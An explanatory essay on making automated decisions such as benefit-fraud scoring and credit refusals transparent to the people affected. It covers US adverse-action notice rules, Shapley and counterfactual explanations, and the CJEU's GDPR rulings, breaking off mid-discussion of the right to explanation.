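# Transparency of automated decision-making systems to the people they affect

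## What there is to see, and who needs to see it

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people. Banks use it to score loan applications, welfare offices to select claims for checking, and employers to sort job applicants before anyone reads a CV. The software may decide alone or produce a score or recommendation that an official signs off on, and the decision counts as automated if the software makes it or largely determines it. The affected person is the one the decision is about, who usually neither chose the system nor operates it. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, often after buying it from another company. Transparency means that affected people can find out what happened to them, and so can the courts, regulators, journalists and advisers who act for them.

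### One claim, four things to see

Ruth, an invented claimant, works irregular shifts in a care home and has received housing benefit for three years. In March her payments stop. The council writes that her claim is under review and asks for six months of bank statements. Ruth doesn't know that the council uses software to score every claim from 0 to 100 for the likelihood of an error. The council reviews any claim that scores above 80 and suspends payment during the review, and hers scored 83.

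The council could tell Ruth that software picked out her claim. Telling a person that a deployer uses, or has used, an automated system on them is called notice. Notice is easy to give, but Ruth learns nothing from it about her own case. Without it, though, she will probably assume that an official read her file and found something, and she won't know that there is a score to ask about.

The council could also give Ruth reasons, which tell a person what led to the decision in their case. It might tell her that her income changed in five of the last six months and that she moved house in January. She can check both facts. If she never moved, the record is wrong and she can contest the decision, which means challenging it as wrong and asking the council to reverse it. Reasons sometimes take the form of a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change in a person's data that would have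 produced a different decision. For example, if Ruth's income had changed only twice, she would have scored 71 and kept her money. Such an explanation is meant to help with recourse, the steps a person can take to get a better decision next time, accepting that this one was correct. It would not help Ruth much, because her income depends on shifts that her employer sets.

Documentation describes how the system works in general: its purpose, the data used to build it, the facts about a claimant that affect the score, the threshold for flagging a claim, and what staff should do with a flagged claim. A welfare adviser who read it might notice that the software treats every change of income as a sign of risk, which would mean that Ruth's problem affects everyone who works irregular shifts.

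That leaves evidence of performance, meaning how the results fall across many people. Suppose the council scored 10,000 claims last year, of which 200 contained an error. The software flagged 1,000 claims, of which 100 contained an error and 900 were sound. Its false positive rate, the share of all sound claims that it flagged, was about 9 percent (900 of 9,800), and the council might quote this figure as a sign that the software works well. But its false discovery rate, the share of flagged claims that were sound, was 90 percent (900 of 1,000).

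Ruth could not compute either number from her own letter, however detailed it was. Nor could she discover from it that the software flagged valid claims from single mothers twice as often as other valid claims. Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025), in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, report a similar point from earlier research on content moderation. A platform may explain a single case to a single user, but a different audience needs large-scale data on individual decisions to expose bias across many cases.

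### Three sources of opacity

In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why people cannot see into automated decision-making systems: secrecy, lack of technical literacy, and the complexity of models that learn from data. Writers on the subject had tended to conflate them. *What's happening inside the black box?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2016) acknowledges that its author had done so before reading Burrell's article.

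Deployers and their suppliers keep systems secret deliberately, and usually defend this by saying that the system is a trade secret or that people would game it if they knew how it worked. Philosophical Disquisitions treats this secrecy as the easiest source of opacity to remove, at least in principle, because people can rewrite secrecy laws. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that the two defences hold much less often than deployers claim. They say disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only if four conditions are all met: the system relies on stand-ins for what it is meant to measure, loose enough to leave room for manipulation; the disclosure concerns traits that people can change; the change is easy enough to be worth making; and it improves the score without improving the person's true eligibility. Ruth cannot easily change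 her shift pattern, so publishing its role in the score would not help her game it. A council that wrote its own software, or paid a contractor to design it to order, has already covered the cost of invention, so the usual argument that trade secrecy rewards innovators does not apply.

Cofone and Strandburg argue that some information, such as error rates broken down by group, can be disclosed without helping people game a system or competitors copy its design. They would require deployers to publish these rates as a condition of using the system, and would treat failure to produce them as a warning sign in itself.

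The second source would remain even if the council published all its code, because Ruth cannot read code. It can exist without anyone having bad motives. As remedies, Philosophical Disquisitions mentions teaching programming in schools and training specialist journalists to translate, and *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) adds independent experts who advise affected people. Of these, only the expert adviser is likely to reach Ruth before her rent is due.

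Complexity is a different obstacle because it stops experts as well. The makers of a learned model supply past cases with known outcomes instead of writing rules by hand, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, sometimes a vast quantity of them, until its scores fit those cases. The resulting model may predict well and still correspond to no rule that a person could state. One remedy is to use a simpler model, which may be less accurate. Cofone and Strandburg note that the loss of accuracy is often small and that the decision-maker chooses the model. So even this kind of opacity is partly the decision-maker's choice.

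### How interpretability research differs

Interpretability research is technical work on how a model turns inputs into outputs, done mostly by and for specialists. It addresses only complexity, one of Burrell's three sources of opacity. A perfect account of how the model arrived at 83 would not release the council from a confidentiality clause in its contract, and it would not mean much to Ruth as researchers write it. But *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) points out that a system able to produce explanations for lay people would also ease the literacy problem.

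An interpretability researcher wants to know what happens inside the model and writes for other researchers and developers. The researcher's account succeeds if it accurately describes the mechanism, so that changing the part it identifies changes the output as predicted. Ruth, a care worker, wants to know why her money stopped, whether that was right, and what she can do about it. Part of the answer lies outside the model, in the council's choice of 80 as the threshold and its rule of suspending payment during a review. The explanation is for her and her adviser. Transparency to affected people succeeds when they, or someone acting for them, can use it.

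A good answer to the researcher's question can be useless for answering Ruth's. Murray-Rust and colleagues complain that most work on explaining AI is too technical for lay users, covers the inside of the model but not its surroundings, and is unconnected to any possibility of change. In experiments they cite by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), people who worked with clear, simple models made no better decisions than others, and too much information made them worse at spotting the model's errors. The two fields overlap in places. Researchers can fit a simple set of rules to a complicated model and provide the rules as an approximate explanation, and only technical work can establish whether the reasons a language model writes for its own output are the ones that produced it.

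### Design beforehand, audit afterwards

People who want to prevent harm from these systems can work on transparency by design or on after-the-fact audits. Transparency by design means making a system visible before or at the time of the decision, through notice, reasons, a simple model or published documentation. In an after-the-fact audit, someone other than the team that runs the system tests its results or inner workings once it exists. The council practises transparency by design when it sends Ruth a letter with reasons. A statistician who takes a year of flagged claims and counts how many were sound is doing an audit. The two approaches overlap a little, since a council can order an audit of a finished system before launch and publish the result with its documentation.

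*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) divides auditors into three kinds. An internal auditor works for the organisation under audit. An external auditor is independent but paid by that organisation, under a contract that typically sets the audit's scope. A third-party auditor has no such contract, and may be a regulator, a journalist or a non-profit group. Internal auditors can talk to the engineers and read the design papers, but according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), the public and other outsiders do not regard their audits as credible or independent. Third parties have more credibility but less access. According to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), most outside studies of online platforms infer what an algorithm does from its outputs, for instance by running fake accounts or collecting data from volunteers, so they learn about effects but rarely about causes. How much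 access an auditor needs depends on the harm in question.

Independent auditing is also rarer than the amount of writing about it might suggest. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on audits of whole AI systems, found that most of the audits lacked an external, independent auditor and that over 66 percent were concepts or proposals.

### Why anyone might owe Ruth an explanation

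All this takes money and staff time, so a deployer may fairly ask why it should bother. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gave a detailed moral answer in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), separate from what European law already requires. Vredenburgh takes a right to be a limit on what decision-makers may do. Such a limit is justified when it is needed to protect an important and widespread interest from a persistent threat, and when nobody could reasonably reject the burden it imposes. The interest here is "informed self-advocacy", which is people's ability to put their interests to those who make the rules, plan their conduct around the rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness.

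The interest matters most in institutions that people cannot avoid and where others have power over them. One of Vredenburgh's examples is IMPACT, a system that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to rate its teachers and used in deciding whom to dismiss. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why. They could not show that their ratings were wrong, and their colleagues could not tell what to do differently.

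Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that people need more than evidence of unfair treatment, even if audits can supply that evidence more easily. Behm applied for a string of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013, each of which required a personality test, and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most people in Behm's position have no such father and, given the same limited evidence, might not recognize anything objectionable, because nobody has told them what the test is supposed to measure or why the employer thinks it relevant.

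Vredenburgh thinks decision-makers owe people less than a full account of every decision. They should state the general rules in plain terms, give the reasons for them, and explain what tends to cause the outcomes the rules reward. They should also provide free experts to help people, much as a caseworker once helped a claimant by pointing out a missing signature. The proposal keeps the cost down and answers the worry that an explanation must be either too simple to be accurate or too complicated to use. But it relies heavily on the experts, and somebody has to fund them.

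Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue in *No right to an explanation* that there is no such right in most cases, or for most kinds of explanation. *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, a short notice from MINT Research, the group with which both are affiliated, summarizes their view that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. They accept, though, that explanations sometimes serve important purposes.

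Two of those purposes, correcting errors and deterrence, don't depend on anyone having a right. Ruth knows that she never moved house and the council doesn't, so telling her what it relied on is an easy way to find the mistake. Deterrence matters because deployers, as Cofone and Strandburg describe them, are agents of the public who may serve themselves instead, for example by using a poor system to save money when the people it harms cannot see how poor it is. A deployer that expects outsiders to examine its error rates has a motive to reduce them beforehand, which protects even claimants who never read the disclosure.

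### Seeing and having power

The best-known objection to all of this comes from a 2018 article by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who argued that seeing a system does not give people power over it. Murray-Rust and colleagues summarise the case as being that advocates of transparency confuse seeing with knowing and assume that a system will stay the same while people examine it. Visibility can also do harm, by strengthening untrustworthy actors or by giving people false confidence that they understand a system too complex to grasp. If Ruth's council publishes forty pages of documentation and offers no appeal, it can call itself open without changing her position. Research on actual disclosures gives the objection some support. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), on the software that Canada uses to sort visa applications, argues that official transparency schemes often suit auditors, regulators and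 technical experts but remain inaccessible or insufficient for the people affected.

This seems right as a warning against treating publication as the end of the job, but it is a much weaker argument for publishing less. People tend to regard technology as more objective than human officials, so they may never consider that a decision is wrong and never contest it, as *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) observes. Ruth will not use whatever power an appeals procedure gives her if she takes the score for a fact. Vredenburgh argues that explanations and appeals depend on each other, because a person cannot overturn a refusal of benefits with an explanation alone, and an appeals process does nothing for people who cannot tell whether they should appeal.

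Visibility can also help people build power they lacked. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, originally had no way to compare notes about the people who hired them. Murray-Rust and colleagues describe how Turkopticon, a tool workers used to report bad employers to one another, let them act together for better jobs even though Amazon had given them no new rights.

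Someone must be able to see a harm before anyone can use power against it, but the person who sees it need not be the one who suffered it. A journalist with a year of the council's data might get Ruth's payments restored without Ruth ever learning her score.

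## Reasons for refused credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give refused applicants their reasons since 1976, when Congress added this duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Scoring software has made or shaped many of these decisions for most of that time, so credit offers decades of experience with giving reasons for automated decisions. Congress passed the Act in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating against women, and the duty to give reasons served the same purpose. A loan officer who must write down his reasons will find it harder to refuse a woman because of her sex. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the Act, adds in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) that knowing the reasons also helps people improve their credit or correct a lender's mistakes.

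### What the lender must send

Owen, another invented applicant, applies for a credit card, and the bank's software refuses him. Regulation B, which sets out lenders' duties under the Act, requires the bank to tell him within 30 days of receiving his complete application. According to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, the written notice must state the decision, identify the bank and its federal regulator, and set out the ban on discrimination. It must also give specific reasons for the refusal or tell Owen that, if he asks within 60 days, he can have them within 30 days of asking.

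Under Regulation B, the bank can't just tell Owen that he missed its qualifying score or fell short of its internal standards. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must describe factors the software actually scored, and that the bank may not leave out a main reason because it looks strange. For example, a lender must disclose "age of automobile" even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. If the bank refuses credit under a fixed rule, such as a bar on anyone with a past bankruptcy, it must name the bankruptcy. The commentary sets no number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

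It also lets a lender name a factor without explaining how or why it counted against Owen, which is probably the system's biggest weakness from his point of view. The lender may write "length of residence" instead of the more informative "too short a period of residence." Most people can guess that the residence was too short. But the sample letter for scored applications, in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, lists "type of occupation" among its reasons, and an applicant who reads that learns neither which occupations score well nor how much his own lowered his score.

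The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 requires lenders to tell refused applicants about the data behind the decision. Under section 615, a lender that relied on a report from a credit bureau, a company that collects people's borrowing records, must name the bureau. It must also tell the applicant that they have 60 days to request a free copy of the report and that they can dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete in it. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score, the range of possible scores and the key factors that lowered it, usually no more than four. If it used information from another source, such as a former landlord, it only has to reveal the nature of that information, and only if the applicant asks in writing.

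The key factors explain the credit bureau's score, which may be only one input to the bank's model, so they can't replace the bank's own reasons. The Act also covers employers who use such reports, and job applicants have tried to apply it to hiring software.

If Owen's credit report shows a loan he never took out, he can dispute it with the credit bureau and apply again. If the bank cites his recent credit applications in its letter, he can stop applying for a while. But neither Act obliges the bank to reopen his case. The system helps people correct their data and try again more than it helps them contest the bank's judgement. European judges later considered this problem in a case about a refused phone contract in Austria.

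### Complex models and the withdrawn circulars

In Circular 2022-03, issued in May 2022, the CFPB said that a lender must give specific reasons for refusing credit however complex its model is, even if it does not understand the model. In Circular 2023-03, issued in September 2023, it said that vague reasons are not enough. If a lender refuses someone because its model counts their profession against them, "insufficient projected income" would probably not satisfy the law, even if the lender regards the profession as a sign of future earnings. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" would probably not be enough either, and the lender would likely have to name the type of shop or the goods.

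The shopping example resembles a real case. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, accused the card company CompuCredit of limiting customers' credit because of purchases at places such as pawn shops and nightclubs. A cardholder whose limit fell after a night out would have had little chance of connecting the two.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, and had not restored either by June 2026. The agency's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) explains that it now wants guidance only where it is necessary and makes compliance cheaper. It also says the agency has less need of guidance because it is cutting its enforcement to what statute requires. It describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

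This changed the legal requirements rather little. The circulars were never binding, and their main points also appear in texts that remain in force. Appendix C still forbids a lender to tick the closest reason on a checklist when the true one is missing, and the commentary still requires lenders to give the true reasons even when they look odd. "The law is still the law," as Diane Thompson of the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) put it, and companies that ignore it risk private lawsuits. The loss of enforcement matters more. Owen can't see the model, so he can't easily tell that the reasons in his letter are false, and he is unlikely to sue over something he doesn't suspect. An examiner with access to the bank's records could find out.

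The CFPB made a larger change in April 2026, when it removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a lender could break the law by using a practice that looked neutral but harmed one group much more than others, unless the practice met a business need that no less harmful practice could meet. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a hostile account by an advocacy group, reports that the rule took effect on 21 July 2026, that opponents have challenged it in court, and that it does not change the duty to give reasons. People can still bring effects-test claims over mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and over other loans under some state laws.

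Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that Colorado, by contrast, will require banks from 1 January 2027 to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers. Banks must also show refused customers all the data the AI used and give them a way to correct it. Owen would then see the figures behind the reasons he was given, as well as the labels.

### From points to reasons

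A scorecard is the simplest kind of credit model. It awards points for each fact about an applicant and adds them up. Owen's bank uses four facts and approves anyone who scores at least 160 out of 250.

| Feature | Points available | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| Age of oldest credit account | Under 2 years: 10; 2–4 years: 30; 5–9 years: 50; 10–14 years: 70; 15 years or more: 90 | 3 years: 30 |
| Share of card limits in use | Over 80%: 10; 51–80%: 30; 31–50%: 45; 11–30%: 60; 10% or less: 70 | 70%: 30 |
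| Credit applications in the past year | 5 or more: 5; 3–4: 20; 1–2: 40; none: 50 | 4: 20 |
| Time in current job | Under 1 year: 10; 1–3 years: 25; 4–9 years: 35; 10 years or more: 40 | 6 years: 35 |

Owen scores 115, which is 45 points too low for approval. The arithmetic is transparent, but it isn't enough to establish why the bank refused him. To say that a feature lowered his score, the bank has to decide how many points he should have received for it.

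The lender could compare Owen's points with the maximum for each feature. He lost 60 points on the age of his oldest account and 40 on card use, so a letter with two reasons would list those. The lender could instead compare him with the average approved applicant, who in this example gets 50, 60, 42 and 33 points on the four features, in the table's order. Owen is then 30 points short on card use, 22 on recent applications and 20 on account age. The letter would now list recent applications instead of account age, even though Owen's data and the model are the same.

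The official commentary gives two other methods as examples and does not name either of these. One compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other with all applicants. At this bank, people who barely pass tend to be long-established borrowers with high balances, and they average 58, 38, 34 and 32 points. All applicants average 40, 45, 33 and 30.

| Feature | Short of maximum | Short of average approved | Short of average narrow pass | Short of average applicant |
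|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of oldest account | 60 | 20 | 28 | 10 |
| Card limits in use | 40 | 30 | 8 | 15 |
| Recent applications | 30 | 22 | 14 | 13 |
| Time in job | 5 | −2 | −3 | −5 |
| Two reasons listed | Account age, card use | Card use, applications | Account age, applications | Card use, applications |

The two methods that the CFPB names would therefore produce different letters for Owen, both lawful. The commentary also allows any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either one. In Owen's case, comparing his points with the average approved applicant's meets that standard, but comparing them with the maximum gives a result that matches neither named method. Hardly anyone has the full 90 points for account age, so measuring from the maximum would also put it in letter after letter simply because it carries the most points.

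A bank whose model uses only four features could list every one on which the applicant fell short. With hundreds of features, it can list only a handful, and which ones it lists depends on the comparison it chooses. The sample letter hints at this when it says the applicant did badly on the listed reasons "compared with other applicants", but it doesn't identify those applicants.

### When the model has no points

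In many machine-learning models, the effect of one fact about an applicant depends on the others. Heavy card use, for example, might be a mild warning sign in someone with twenty years of credit history and a serious one in someone with three. These models have no fixed table of points, so the bank needs another way to work out how much each fact contributed to the refusal.

The most popular way to measure how much each feature contributed to a prediction comes from a 1953 paper by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley on how to split a team's winnings fairly among its members. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted it to machine learning in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). The method starts from the model's average prediction for a reference group, switches the features to the applicant's values one at a time, and records how much the prediction changes at each step.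 The size of each change can depend on the order of the switches, so the method averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

Suppose a model's average predicted risk of default is 6 percent. With Owen's short credit history alone the figure is 8 percent, with his heavy card use alone it is 10 percent, and with both it is 20 percent. If history is added first, it adds 2 points and card use adds 12. If card use is added first, it adds 4 points and history adds 10. Averaged over the two orders, history adds 6 points and card use adds 8, which together make up the full 14-point rise. Ten features can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so the software usually relies on shortcuts or samples.

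For a plain scorecard, a feature's Shapley value is the applicant's points for that feature minus the reference group's average. The last three columns of the second table are therefore Shapley values with the sign reversed, each for a different reference group. One reason two honest explanations can differ is that they compare the applicant with different people.

Correlated features cause another problem for Shapley values. If the software changes one feature and keeps the rest the same, it can create unrealistic applicants, such as a 19-year-old with a 15-year-old credit account. It can instead use only realistic combinations, but then a feature that the model never uses may get part of the blame because it is correlated with one that the model does use. Regulation B would not allow the lender to give that feature as a reason, because lenders may list only factors that their system scored.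 Other methods fit a simple linear model, instead of using Shapley values, to the complex model's behaviour on inputs close to the applicant's, but the results depend on how "close" is defined.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues measured how often explanation methods disagree. They ran six methods on four real datasets and found frequent disagreement. The data scientists they surveyed tended to resolve it with their own rules of thumb. This may be tolerable in research, but a refused applicant gets one letter and never learns whether another method would have given different reasons.

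FinRegLab, a non-profit research centre, worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford to test whether commercial tools could help lenders identify why a credit model refused an applicant. Their study, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), applied tools from seven companies, along with open-source tools, to credit models of varying complexity. To check whether a tool had identified features that drove a refusal, the researchers changed those features and measured how much the model's predicted risk changed. Some tools identified such features reliably. No tool was best at every task, different tools could name different features for the same refusal, and the results depended on how people used a tool as well as on which one they chose.

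This gives some support to the argument behind circular 2022-03, because it means that a lender with a complex model can usually find the real reasons for a refusal if it makes the effort. But a bank that buys a tool and uses it unmodified and untested could send thousands of letters giving the wrong reasons, and the recipients would find it hard to notice.

### What Owen would have to change

A list of reasons doesn't tell Owen how far he fell short or what would have been enough. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed a different kind of answer in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They wanted an explanation to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, and they thought a counterfactual could serve all of these aims without revealing the model. The lender looks for the smallest change to the applicant's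 data that would have produced an approval. In their notation, it searches for a changed applicant x′ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part measures how far the model's output for the changed applicant, f(x′), is from the desired output, y′. The weight λ increases until the two are close enough. The second part, d, is the distance between the real applicant, x, and the changed one. Years and percentages have different units, so d divides each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much that feature typically varies across the data.

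Owen's bank can work this out by hand, because the first part only requires a score of at least 160. The only single change that would have been enough is having an account at least 15 years old. He would have scored 165 if he had used 30 percent of his card limits and either made two applications in the past year or had an oldest account that was five years old.

The formula compares those two by dividing each change by the typical variation in that factor, assumed here to be 20 percentage points for card use, one application for recent applications, four years for account age and three years for time in a job. Cutting card use from 70 to 30 percent counts as 2 units. Two fewer applications add another 2, for a total of 4, while two more years of account age add only half a unit, for a total of 2.5. No other combination that reaches 160 has a smaller total, so the formula selects the version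 with the older account.

That answer is the worse advice. Owen could pay down his cards and let two applications pass out of the twelve-month window in less than a year, but his account needs two years to age. If he applies for nothing during those two years, all four applications will also drop out of the window, and he will score 195. The counterfactual assumes that his account ages while his number of recent applications stays the same, which could happen only if he applied for more credit.

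Showing refused applicants a nearby point in the data that would be approved may not help them, because they may be unable to make the changes needed to reach it. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2019), by Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu, addresses part of this problem with a method that searches only among changes a person could make, though someone still has to specify which changes those are.

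Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan object in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020) that nobody can settle this from the data alone. People can change the same feature through different actions, which may have different side effects. Owen might lower his card use by paying off debt or by moving it to a new loan, which would add an application to his record. How much a feature varies across applicants is also a poor guide to how hard it is to change, as the account-age example shows. Advice that improves a person's credit score can also harm other parts of their life. Owen might pay down his cards with the money he had saved for car repairs and then be unable to get to work.

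The method also depends on the model staying the same. If the bank retrains it in spring, Owen may follow every recommendation in the letter and still be refused. Even if he is approved, the interest rate may be higher than he can afford, since lenders set rates as well as approving or refusing applications.

Barocas and his co-authors worry most about the power this gives the lender. Several counterfactuals are usually true at once, and the lender chooses which to send. A bank that sells consolidation loans has a reason to prefer the one about card debt. To choose well on Owen's behalf, the lender would need to know a lot about his life, which is hard to reconcile with respecting his independence. It could send him every option and let him choose, but a long enough list would start to reveal how the model works.

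These objections apply to ordinary reasons as well as to counterfactuals, as the paper's title indicates. They are strong objections to sending people one computed suggestion and calling it recourse, but they are weaker where the model is simple. If the bank published its scorecard and pass mark, Owen could work out his own way to qualify, and he knows better than the bank whether he can spare the money. The usual worry that applicants will game the scorecard has little force here, because someone who pays down debt has probably become a safer borrower, which is a real improvement by the test Cofone and Strandburg propose.

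### How people read explanations

All of this assumes that recipients understand what lenders send them. Experiments have tested this assumption, but they have measured different things. A person can feel fairly treated without understanding the decision, or understand it without noticing that it is wrong.

In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), Reuben Binns and colleagues studied how fair people felt automated decisions were. They showed people hypothetical decisions about matters such as loans and insurance, with one of four kinds of explanation: how much each factor counted, what change would have altered the result, a similar past case, or statistics about people in the same categories. They interviewed 19 people in a laboratory, then ran two online experiments, one in which each of 325 people saw a single kind of explanation and one in which 65 people saw several.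 The kind of explanation affected people's sense of justice mainly when they could compare kinds, and explanations that cited a similar past case then did worst. Among people who saw only one kind, as real applicants do when they get a single letter, differences between the scenarios outweighed any effect of the explanation.

Rasel, Amlan and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness*, describe a later experiment that added a fifth kind of explanation, a statement that the system had passed an audit. Explanations generally improved people's understanding, but their judgements of fairness depended more on whether the decision was favourable than on the explanation. The summary gives no sample or effect sizes, so it doesn't show how much more. If the finding holds, a lender can't judge its letters by asking customers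 whether they felt fairly treated, because the answers will mostly depend on whether the customers were refused credit.

People seem to value information for its own sake. In *"There Is Not Enough Information"* (2022), Jakob Schoeffer, Niklas Kuehl and Yvette Machowski gave participants different amounts of explanation for automated loan decisions, and those who saw more were more likely to consider the explanation adequate. Participants also asked to know whether a factor counted for or against the applicant, which American lenders may leave out.

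Greta Warren, Mark Keane and Ruth Byrne measured understanding directly in *Features of Explainability* (2022). Their 127 volunteers learned about a simple system that judged whether a driver was over the legal alcohol limit, then predicted its decisions. Counterfactual explanations helped them predict better than no explanation did, but no better than explanations that gave the cause. The volunteers still found the counterfactual explanations more satisfying and trusted them more. People can therefore be more satisfied with an explanation without understanding the system any better, so asking them which explanation they like may be a poor way to choose between explanations.

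There is less evidence on spotting errors, and it is mixed. Experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that extra detail could make people worse at noticing a model's mistakes, but the participants were estimating apartment prices and had no special knowledge of the apartments. Owen, like Ruth, knows the facts of his own case and could spot a wrong one without understanding the model. That is a good argument for Colorado's requirement to show people the data, although none of these experiments tested it on people whom a lender had refused.

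There is better evidence that information about credit can change what real borrowers do. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (2021), by Tatiana Homonoff, Rourke O'Brien and Abigail Sussman, reports a field experiment with more than 400,000 student-loan borrowers. Borrowers who received messages saying they could look up their credit score made fewer late payments and ended up with slightly higher scores. In a follow-up survey, they were also less likely to overestimate their score. The borrowers had not just been refused credit, and the messages concerned a score, so the result supports recourse more than it supports any particular form of reasons.

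None of this helps much against discrimination, which the duty was originally meant to combat. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained publicly that Apple's new credit card, issued by Goldman Sachs, had given him a limit twenty times his wife's, although the couple filed joint tax returns. Apple's customer service could not explain the difference. The couple noticed the gap only because they could compare two decisions, and even then they couldn't tell whether the cause was her sex or something in their separate credit records.

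New York's financial regulator opened an investigation within days of the complaint and examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation*, published about sixteen months later, in March 2021, found no unlawful discrimination but criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency, which had left people to draw their own conclusions. By then Apple had started a programme that gave some refused applicants monthly steps towards approval.

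## A refused phone contract in Austria and the European right to an explanation

American lenders must give Owen their reasons, but they don't have to reconsider his application. European law lets people contest some automated decisions and requires organisations to tell them something about how the software works. Lawyers disagreed for years over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. A woman in Austria who was refused a cheap phone contract brought the case that settled most of the disagreement.

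### Ten euros a month

A mobile phone company refused a woman, identified in court papers as CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month, because an automated credit check had found her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company then called Bisnode Austria, had carried out the check. These facts come from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the judgment in her case by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court.

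CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The company challenged the order in the Federal Administrative Court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything it had not already told her. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" in calculating her score. On 23 October 2019 the court ruled that the company had not told her enough, or at least had not justified withholding the rest.

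That ruling was final, but Dun & Bradstreet still gave CK no further information. She asked the City of Vienna, which enforces such rulings, to make the company comply. The city refused, saying the company had already told her enough. CK then took her case to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which had to work out exactly what the company should hand over and appointed an expert to help.

The expert thought CK needed her personal data, the formula, the value she had received on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also thought the company should list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its answers.

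The Vienna court had good reason to want a check. The information Dun & Bradstreet had given CK, including a score, showed that her credit was very good, but the phone company had apparently acted on a profile that showed the opposite. CK could see without technical knowledge that the explanation did not fit the refusal.

In February 2022 the Vienna court referred the case to the CJEU, which paused it while deciding a similar case from Germany. The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025, more than five years after the order CK was trying to enforce.

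### Who has to explain

The case depended on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. The GDPR places duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A deployer is normally a controller, and so is a company that calculates scores for others.

Article 13 covers data that an organisation collects from the person directly, and Article 14 covers data it gets elsewhere. Both require an organisation that makes certain automated decisions to tell the person, without being asked, that it does so and to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences for the person. CK relied on Article 15, which lets a person request the same information later, as well as a copy of their data.

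Article 22 covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. People have a right not to be subject to these decisions, but an organisation may still make them if it needs them for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

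Credit bureaus could argue that none of this applied to them, because they calculate scores and others decide whether to refuse an applicant. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known bureau, was in that position in the German case, according to *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*, a commentary on the judgment. A lender had refused a loan to a person known as OQ after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which would not disclose how it weighted the data.

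On 7 December 2023 the CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it relies heavily on it. The judges reasoned that people would otherwise be unable to get an explanation, because the duty to explain the score would fall only on the lender, which would not know how the bureau had calculated it.

### The argument over the right

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman helped start the argument in 2016 when they said in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* that the new law would create such a right. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist...* (2017). They pointed out that the GDPR mentions an explanation of a particular decision only in recital 71, a part of the preamble that guides interpretation but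 is not binding. The articles require organisations to give information about "logic" and "envisaged consequences", which they could provide before deciding anything. On this reading, CK could learn how Dun & Bradstreet scored people in general, but not why it had given her that score.

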